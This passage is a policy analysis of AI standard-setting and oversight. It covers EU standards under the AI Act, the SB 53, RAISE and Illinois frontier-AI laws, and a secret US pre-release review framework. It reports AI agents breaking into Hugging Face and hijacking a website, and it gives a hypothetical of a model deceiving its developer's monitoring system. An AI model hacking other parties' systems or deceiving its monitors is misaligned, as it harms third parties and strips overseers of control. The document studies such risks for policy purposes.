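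The EU pays four organisations to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. Small Business Standards leads the working group on quality and risk management, and the trade union confederation ETUC leads the inclusiveness group. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits those experts with contributing to EN 18286 from the beginning. This suggests that large technology companies do not completely dominate the work, at least in the quality and risk management group.

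But taking part in standards work is expensive, mostly because it goes on for years. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for standards work across all fields, and ANEC receives €1.37 million. A large company could afford to spend that much on AI standards alone. The environmental group ECOS, which receives €833,000, seems to follow the AI work without joining the technical discussions. O'Keefe and colleagues add that access to a single standard often costs hundreds of dollars.

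The Commission defends the system by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies are the main users of those specifications. Standards bodies also work by consensus, continuing until nobody has a serious objection left. This is slow, but it protects weaker participants as well as strong ones, because a union with one expert can hold out for an answer to its objection. When CEN and CENELEC shortened the procedure in 2025, several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

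The case for secrecy is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the committee to publish its experts' affiliations, its consultants' clients and its minutes. The Commission answered that drafts have no legal effect before they are cited, so the public has no overriding right to the papers behind them, and that releasing those papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. That may be correct in law for the drafts, which the bodies hope to sell, but a list of employers has no commercial value. *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) reports that the Ombudswoman asked the Commission to do more on November 27, 2026. Without the minutes, critics of JTC 21 lack the same evidence that critics of the code of practice lack.

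### Attempts to shorten the wait

Besides cutting stages from the procedure, the EU has tried checking drafts earlier. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft AI standard and found problems with the level of detail, the structure and how the standards fitted together. Finding these faults early should reduce rejections at the end.

The Commission also considered using ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that had been available since 2023. It concluded that the standard could not satisfy Article 17 because its concept of risk and overall aim were too different from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write EN 18286.

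If the standards bodies fail, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" under Article 41 of the Act. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Officials who answer to Parliament would then do the drafting, but the AI Office would need engineers and would probably have to ask the same companies for advice. In the meantime, the Commission can issue guidance, which is quicker but gives companies no presumption of conformity. The Omnibus requires guidance by August 1, 2027, on how makers of AI products can combine the Act with the safety laws they already follow.

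The same law removed a different shortcut, the Commission's power to extend the code of practice by implementing act to companies that refused to sign.

Review clauses require someone to re-examine a rule after it has taken effect. The AI Act requires the Commission to keep the list of banned practices under review, and in 2026 legislators added systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. This was two years after the Act entered into force, and by then such images were so common that anyone could see the problem without inside information.

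## Reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires each large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety rules, and to report to the state on some of what happens inside the company. The law was in force sixteen months after the governor first asked for advice, while European standards bodies took more than three years to finish one standard for the AI Act. California moved faster partly because it left the technical content to the developers.

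Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill than SB 53, in 2024. According to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, Newsom convened a group of experts that September, and their work became the California report by Bommasani and colleagues. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 takes up the report's call for disclosure that gives later policymakers better evidence. Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

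### Who has to report, and what they publish

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the text of the act in GovBuddy's *SB 53*. The act therefore adds training stages together, a point the draft federal reporting rule had left unclear.

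Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the clause on fines mentions only large developers.

A large developer's published framework must describe how it handles ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a capability dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and risks from using models inside the company. It must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards. The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion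 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human supervision, or a model evading control.

California doesn't set the thresholds or the safeguards. An analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that the bill prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage these risks. Under SB 53, each developer therefore writes its own standard, which becomes binding because the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore gives companies some incentive to promise little.

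### What the state can learn before release

| Filing | When | Who receives it | What it can reveal about unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed every year | The public | General procedures for internal use and for protecting weights |
| Transparency report | By the release date | The public | Nothing before release |
| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services (OES) | The developer's own view of the risks of models that only its staff use |
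| Critical safety incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | OES | Serious incidents during internal use |
| Employee's disclosure | At any time | Attorney General, federal authorities or company managers | Dangers and violations that the employee knows about |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

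The quarterly summary is the most useful of these filings for keeping up with the technology. Unlike the EU's Model Reports, it can reach officials while a model is still only in internal use. But the act doesn't specify what a summary must contain, or even require it to identify the model. It also doesn't require developers to report planned training runs or forecasts of what the next model will do.

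### Following one model through the law

Suppose a large developer finishes training a model in January 2027, gives it to its own programmers on February 1 and releases it on September 1. The developer assesses the risks of internal use in January and files its summaries at the end of each quarter.

1. On March 31 it sends OES a summary of the January assessment, five months before the public sees the model. The summary goes through a confidential portal, which appears on the page of Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. OES must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the public can't obtain the summary under the state's public-records law.
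2. On May 10 staff discover that the model has been deceiving the company's monitoring system during ordinary work. If this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, the developer has until May 25 to report it to OES, and must state that it happened during internal use. The same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it would not count.
3. On September 1 the developer publishes a transparency report, which summarises its assessments of the model's catastrophic risks, the results, and how far outsiders took part. It can remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the original for five years.
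4. In 2028 OES covers the May incident in its annual report to the Legislature and the governor, with the company's identity removed. OES has no duty to publish anything about the quarterly summaries.

OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports and employees' disclosures to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The provision that allows this doesn't mention the summaries of internal use, which are the only regular filings about unreleased models, so a drafter at NIST has no clear way to read them.

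Brookings, a think tank, praises the law's yearly framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". The information arrives continuously, but the act doesn't specify what OES should do with at least the quarterly summaries.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. California said the attack didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI disclosed its role anyway (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

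The definition of a critical safety incident explains this result. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

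Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The fourth category comes closest, but it requires deception of the developer, so a break-in at another company isn't enough by itself. Pho's article in Mission Local adds that the law did not cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, or one in May in which OpenAI's agents reportedly hijacked a German website. State attorneys general instead wrote to OpenAI themselves, in a letter dated August 4 and published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026).

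A spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", but its updating clause covers only three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether to change them. The clause does not cover "critical safety incident", the definition that failed in July. The Legislature would also have to pass any change.

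The three definitions need review. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. The second requirement is welcome because only the developer now knows exactly how much computation it used.

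OES can also update the incident rules by designating a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least as strict as California's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, and if it does, breaking the document's requirements violates state law. The federal incident practices of October 2026 probably don't qualify yet, because they let companies decide how serious an incident is.

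### Employees as a source

An employee can tell the state things that the company left out of its summary. SB 53 forbids developers to punish covered employees, or use contracts to silence them, when the employees have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or that it has broken the act. Employees can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the disclosures to directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

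The main weakness of California's new whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but a researcher who trains the next model, and perhaps knows best what it will be able to do, may not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still protects other staff who report violations, but they don't get the new protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

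### What New York and Illinois changed

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then amended it to resemble California's SB 53. The two laws now require identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

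New York's law still differs from California's in four ways. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer must file a statement of its identity and ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must pay a share of the cost of handling these statements, as Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules, so New York could adjust some details without another vote. Finally, New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

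The ownership statement may arrive early, but it contains no information about what a model can do. The office's power to write rules could do more to reduce lag, if the office learns enough from the filings to use that power well.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it follows its own framework. This requirement takes effect on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the requirement unique among the three states. The law firm Akerman notes that California and New York have no clear mechanism yet for verifying compliance. An auditor could find that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but a company with a weak framework could still pass by following it.

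California's SB 53 and the Illinois law both require an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes this requirement as going beyond California's law. Illinois lets employees use its own attorney general's hotline, while only California expressly lets them sue over retaliation under its frontier AI law, according to Wilson Sonsini.

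### Who decides who may assess a developer

On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on outside assessors. The first, *SB 813* (text on GovBuddy), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. The agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, independence and handling of conflicts of interest. Assessors may accept normal fees from the companies they assess, but the fees can't depend on the result. Companies don't have to hire an assessor. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as evidence but doesn't decide the case.

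An earlier draft would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards and more advanced safety standards for assessing AI systems, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the final law, applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the state judges the applicants.

The agency must set up working groups to help identify standards and develop the criteria. The groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers can catch self-serving claims from rival firms, but the firms share an interest in assessors who are easy to satisfy. The agency will report the groups' findings to the Legislature, which should at least leave a better record than the EU's workshops for model providers did.

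The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 1, 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405*. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of finishing an audit. The official summary of the final version mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit and a general rule against conflicts of interest. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The upper figure equals what the federal government spends on CAISI.

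An assessor can depend on a developer for more than fees. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and a model from the same family as the attackers, according to an article on the *California is deciding who may verify AI* page from Senator Jerry McNerney's office. This doesn't show that METR softened its findings, but an investigation that needs the developer's model and computing credits would be hard to run if the developer refused to provide them.

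### Enforcement, and how developers shaped the bills

OES doesn't appear to have published how many reports it has received. Its first anonymised report on incidents and the Attorney General's on employee disclosures are due from January 2027. No fine under SB 53 has become public.

The best-known accusation came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". Vague wording helps a company in a dispute over a rule it wrote itself. A court could reject the company's reading, but only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty.

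Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and OpenAI lobbied against it. The California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed it unless amended, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The bill's revenue threshold was then $100 million, and it was later raised to $500 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law.

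The whistleblower chapter counts misuse of model weights that damages property as a critical safety incident, while the reporting chapter covers only death and injury. This difference may be a sign that the reporting chapter was narrowed late in drafting, but it doesn't show who asked for the change. The case for weak capture is about as good as it was for the EU code, because the final law moved towards what companies wanted but still imposed duties that OpenAI and the trade groups had resisted.

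In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a disaster, but that tougher rules could also hold back its competitors. Using regulation to hold back competitors would be closer to the capture Stigler described. A revenue threshold of $500 million limits this danger because it spares new firms most of the cost of complying.

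People also move between advisory work, government and AI developers. *Trust but Verify* advises California on how to implement SB 53. One of its contributors has since joined OES, another has since joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

### Burden, patchwork and too few readers

Companies object to the cost of compliance. This objection is fairly weak for large developers, since SB 53 mostly makes voluntary commitments mandatory and lets developers put the required information in the model documents they already publish. Audits are a more serious expense. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Business Software Alliance raised this concern about AB 1405 and added that AI auditing was still developing.

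New York and Illinois have so far largely copied California's law, so a developer can use one framework for all three states. SB 53 also blocks California's cities and counties from adopting new rules on catastrophic AI risk. But developers still face different deadlines and agencies in each state, and could face more if other states write their own laws. Even Anthropic would prefer a federal law, and federal preemption could displace all of these statutes.

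It is also unclear whether the states have people who can understand the reports. The volume should be manageable, because ten large developers filing quarterly would send OES only 40 summaries a year. It is harder to find staff who can tell when a reassuring summary leaves out the important test. SB 53 appropriated no money for this. Charging developers, as New York will, could pay for such staff, and in Illinois auditors will do some of the checking at the companies' expense.

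Other critics want the laws to do more. CalMatters (2025) reports complaints that SB 53 ignores disinformation, discrimination and environmental harm. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that transparency alone is not enough, because a developer can disclose a danger and release the model anyway. Supporters can answer that disclosure was meant to come first and inform stronger rules later. Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026) reports that California recommended further legislation on November 18, 2026, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. The recommendations came before OES's first report on incidents was due.

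## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

While states passed laws requiring developers to report, the federal government asked developers to show it their models voluntarily. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, called for a review of the most capable models before release. Officials finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 and went through it with a group of companies, but have not published it. Outsiders have had to infer its contents from the order, press leaks and a lawsuit.

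### From ninety days to thirty

The order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that Trump had postponed signing the order in May. The signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in an earlier version.

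David Sacks, who had led AI policy at the White House, called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release. He added that lawyers had told him the days were calendar days, not business days. He also expected the reviews to cover only models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", not every new version.

Developers already spend some weeks on final tests, so a 30-day review can run alongside them. A 90-day review would probably have forced a company to hand over a less finished model or postpone the launch. Sacks was right that the shorter period suits the companies, but it also gives officials less notice of new models.

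### What the order set up

Section 3 of the order gave agencies 60 days to design a four-part process (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop classified benchmarks for a model's skill at cyber operations. They also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". NIST and several White House officials are consulted.
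2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose these partners, which get the model early so that they can help protect critical infrastructure.

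The order required the framework to include terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. It also rules out using this section of the order to create a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, although many press accounts describe them as coming before public release. If a trusted partner such as an electricity company gets a model on September 1 and the public gets it on October 1, the government's access could start on August 2, sixty days before the public's. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offers three days has still complied.

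The NSA has to maintain its benchmarks whether or not anyone volunteers, and it can run them on any model it can buy or download. But the order gives it no way to obtain an unreleased model that the developer wants to withhold. Companies can therefore keep unreleased models out of the NSA's oversight under the order, although Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, says they cannot opt out.

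The law firm Ropes & Gray notes in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency, not a civilian body such as NIST, makes the final decision. NIST only advises in this framework, although it is the agency that writes public guidance on AI. Its centre still tests models under separate agreements with developers.

### The meeting of August 4

On Monday, August 3, a White House official said that the framework had met its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had given feedback on a draft. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these three companies and Meta had not yet seen the details. Both accounts could be right if the three companies had commented on an early draft but had not seen the final version.

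The White House went through the framework the next day with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and a variety of smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies agreed to the arrangement. The administration said it had no plans to publish the framework. The order had classified the benchmarks but not the framework, and the official who spoke to Axios did not claim that the framework was classified. The official said that something being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

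Several people briefed on the meetings described the framework's contents to reporters anyway. Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". Various officials, rather than a single office, will carry out the review. The models must stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them.

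The framework excludes open models and reportedly states that nothing in it restricts them after release. Nolan notes that this leaves out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases from Chinese companies. Including those would have made little difference, since Moonshot or DeepSeek would be unlikely to send an unreleased model to the NSA. The exclusion matters more for American open models. They can't be recalled after release, so reviewing them beforehand would be more useful than reviewing closed models.

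Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If she is right, the framework would restrict internal deployment, which few other rules do. But the word could equally refer to government employees, because the order asks for protection against insiders when officials handle a company's model. Outsiders can't tell which reading is correct because the framework is unpublished.

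### What late submission costs a standards writer

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This is reasonable for a security review because customers will use the finished model, and a test of an early version could miss skills the model gains in later training.

Late access to a model is a problem for anyone who needs time to write a standard. Suppose a developer has a usable early version on March 1 and plans to release the finished model on September 1, and NIST needs five months to turn new findings into guidance, about the time between its May workshop and the incident practices of October 2026. If the government tests the March version, the guidance can appear around August 1, a month before the model. If the government first sees the model on August 2, the guidance appears in early January, four months after release. By then,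 at the faster of the doubling times discussed earlier, the best models could do tasks about twice as long as they could in September.

The order itself seems to allow for earlier contact, since developers can ask about models "under development". To answer, the NSA would need some information about the model, perhaps early test results or the developer's forecast. Axios found that companies wanted these answers early to help them plan. The government could therefore still get some forward-looking information through the framework, but it isn't known what a company must submit with its question.

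Even early findings would be hard to share with the people who draft standards. The order lets officials share assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate" and does not mention standards bodies. A NIST employee with a security clearance might be allowed to read the results, but could not copy a classified threshold into a public document.

Secrecy might reduce lag, because the agencies can presumably change a classified threshold without publishing a proposal and inviting comments. They could therefore update it more readily as models change, but outsiders would not know if they failed to do so.

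### Which models have been through it

CBS News (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company submitted its Astra model for review. The result does not appear to be public. Companies do not have to disclose that they took part, and the government does not have to publish its findings, so other models may have been reviewed without the public knowing.

The government had also reviewed models before the framework existed. Forlini reports that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model, 3.5 Flash Cyber. In June, the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company on security before the models became available again.

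That episode makes the voluntary nature of the reviews less reassuring, because a company deciding whether to submit a model knows that officials have another way to stop the model. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". His description goes further than the evidence. No one has shown that the government threatened a company for declining a review, although it would be hard for outsiders to find out if it had.

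### The lawsuit over the text

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act. In its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), it also asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On September 1 it sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments, as it explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

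Two weeks later it narrowed the request. It still wanted the text, the list of trusted partners, the legal authority, and the terms on which AI companies join GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse the order had told the Treasury to set up for finding and fixing software flaws. On October 30 the government answered that it had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and would release none of them, even in part, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

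The government had to list what it was withholding, including a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31, which is presumably the framework itself. It cited exemptions for classified information, information that another statute keeps secret, and privileged communications within government. The classification exemption is surprising after the official's remark to Axios in August, though it may apply only to some passages. The privilege exemption mostly protects drafts and internal advice, so it is an awkward fit for a finished document that officials had gone over with companies.

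Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) objects that the government is applying the framework under "unknown legal authorities". The order cites only the Constitution and US law in general. Biden needed the Defense Production Act to force companies to report, but a government generally needs much less authority to look at something a company offers it. Legal authority would become a serious question if companies could not really refuse.

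The White House does not appear to have published the text since. In September it turned to company-run controls and outside auditors under its accord with six technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts this lighter approach with the June order.

### How much needs to be secret

There are good reasons to classify some of this. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* but accepts that a public benchmark could help adversaries work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A developer that knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. The results could also help attackers, a worry that reportedly led officials to pause CAISI's public reports. Semafor's *View* column adds that the real purpose may be to give the government a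 head start on new cyber capabilities. The government would want to keep those private anyway, and on this view there isn't yet much of a safety standard to hide.

Secrecy gives limited protection against gaming the threshold, because the companies with the most reason to game it are the ones that submit models, and the order allows officials to share assessments with them. Hickok presumes that these companies will learn how their own models scored. If so, the threshold would be hidden most effectively from researchers, small companies and the public, who have no model to adjust.

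Those groups have reasons to want it. A small developer can't plan a release around a review if it doesn't know whether its model will count. Researchers can't judge whether the threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it the same way to every company. Hickok notes that even many security staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not know the criteria. Axios reported that allied governments had been waiting for the framework, and that it was unclear whether any of them could become trusted partners.

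On September 9 more than 25 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had signatories ranging from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had attacked Biden's reporting rule. The letter accepted that some portions might have to stay secret, but asked for the standards, requirements and structure to be made public. It also argued that Congress needed the text while working on AI legislation.

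Publishing part of the framework seems feasible. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* says there is no justification for hiding the definitions of "covered model" and "state of the art". Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests copying export controls on hardware, which use public measures such as processor speed to screen products. Officials could keep the detailed tests classified and publish a simple measure of computing power or capability that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. Computing power would be a rough guide to cyber skill, as the dispute over the Biden rule showed, but a rough guide is enough for a company to know when to ask officials about a review.

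### Whether the industry captured it

No statute governs these reviews, so a critic applying Carpenter and Moss's test would have to define the public interest from another source, such as the order's stated aim of protecting American systems against new threats. By that aim, the public interest is for officials to learn of a dangerous cyber capability early enough for defenders to prepare.

Some of the known changes moved away from this and towards what developers want. The review shrank from 90 days to 30, and companies may submit models just before launch. But a draft is a questionable baseline for comparison, as it was for the EU code. The government has gained something compared with before Mythos, when there was no such framework. The large closed developers also carry the whole burden of the review, while open ones are exempt.

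Critics also fear the kind of capture Stigler described, in which rules hold competitors back. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports the coalition's argument that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers while everyone else has to work without seeing the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) found that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations, though Forlini's sources saw some smaller companies at the August meeting. Nolan reports a worry that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", but also the opposite view, that companies trying to catch up could benefit from facing fewer obstacles. It is too early to know which effect is larger.

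There is not enough evidence to settle the test's last step, intent and effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but their comments are not public. Sacks's enthusiasm shows that the shorter review suited the companies, but it doesn't show that they asked for it or that asking changed the outcome. The administration had its own reasons to regulate lightly, having promised in the order itself not to "stifle" innovation with burdensome regulation. Capture is therefore plausible but unproven. Secrecy is a large part of the reason, since the companies' comments and the successive drafts could settle much of the question.

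### Separating the tester from the standard-setter

The NSA helps to write the benchmarks, and its director decides which models meet the threshold. On October 9, 2026, Mingyan (Iris) Liu proposed a way to divide these jobs in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. She was concerned that officials could hold back a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and that no outside expert would be able to notice.

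Her proposal assigns the testing to federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Universities or nonprofits run these centres, which already have secure facilities and staff with security clearances. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they could not depend on fees from AI developers for income.

| Task | Under the order | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
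| Write the classified benchmarks | Treasury, NSA and CISA | The same agencies |
| Test the model | Left to the framework | A federally funded research centre |
| Decide whether the model is covered | NSA director | NSA director, using the centre's report |
| Set criteria for trusted partners | Not provided for | NIST, after public comment |

For each threshold, the centre would report whether a model exceeds it, falls short of it or can't be placed on either side, and would explain its methods and the limits of its tests. The Federation of American Scientists suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, for perhaps 15 to 30 evaluations a year at the start. The first year would cost at least three times the annual budget of NIST's testing centre, CAISI. Liu considered CAISI for the job but thought it was too poorly funded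 and unlikely to be acceptable to agencies that want to keep the work within national security.

The proposal protects the tests from developers' influence better than from the government's. The Defense Department sponsors these research centres and is also the parent of the NSA, which would set the standards, so the testers would still depend on the standard-setter's parent for money. Liu concedes that the centres are "not perfectly insulated". Her model is FedRAMP, the federal programme in which independent assessors check the security of cloud services and agencies make the final decision. But FedRAMP's requirements are public, so a cloud company can challenge an assessor's reading of them, which would be much harder for an AI developer if the benchmarks were classified.

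The other half of the proposal would produce a public standard. Early access to a powerful model gives a company a commercial advantage, so without published criteria the government could end up rewarding firms it already knows. Liu cites a group that CISA set up in 2021 to share information about cyberattacks. CISA never published clear criteria for joining, and the first members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft. CISA's advisers later told it to explain how others could join.

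NIST would instead judge applicants by what they do. A trusted partner would need a specific role in protecting critical infrastructure, enough security to keep the model from leaking, and logs of how it used the model. Its commercial advantage should also match the public benefit, which is fair but would be very hard to measure. Being a developer's customer would neither qualify nor disqualify an applicant. NIST could write the criteria for about $2.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of the testing. Liu wanted the criteria published before the first reviews began, but OpenAI had already submitted Astra by the time her memo appeared.

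## Standards the developers write for themselves

While the White House kept its review framework unpublished, developers were working on standards of their own. OpenAI would pursue them with other laboratories "with or without government support", wrote Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. (Lehane is the company's chief global affairs officer.)

He thought the most urgent subject was monitoring, where developers know things that committees don't. OpenAI began to monitor everything its Astra model did in a task, including its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also required an alignment test before wider use inside the company. A committee that has never run a monitoring system like this would have to guess how often it raises false alarms and what it misses.

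Developers can also write standards themselves, without waiting for a legislature or a public consultation, and they have commercial reasons to. A shared standard saves them from proving the same thing separately to every customer, and it might persuade legislators that a stricter law is unnecessary. If it requires only what the leading companies already do, complying takes them little extra work but takes their smaller rivals more.

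### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on its members' practices, such as how to structure a safety framework, test for dangerous biological and cyber skills, and count training compute. SIIA wanted the Commerce Department to adopt the Forum's principles for counting compute for its reporting rule.

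In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. If one company finds that a series of innocent-looking questions can get its model to give instructions for making a pathogen, the same questions may work on a competitor's model. A warning lets the competitor fix the weakness before anyone exploits it, and sooner than any standards committee could respond.

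The agreement is between companies, however. Governments can read the Forum's public reports, which describe how companies test but not what their next models can do. The public doesn't know how much of the confidential material the companies pass on to officials. A developer could therefore hear about a competitor's worrying new capability before any regulator does.

### Appia and its thirteen founders

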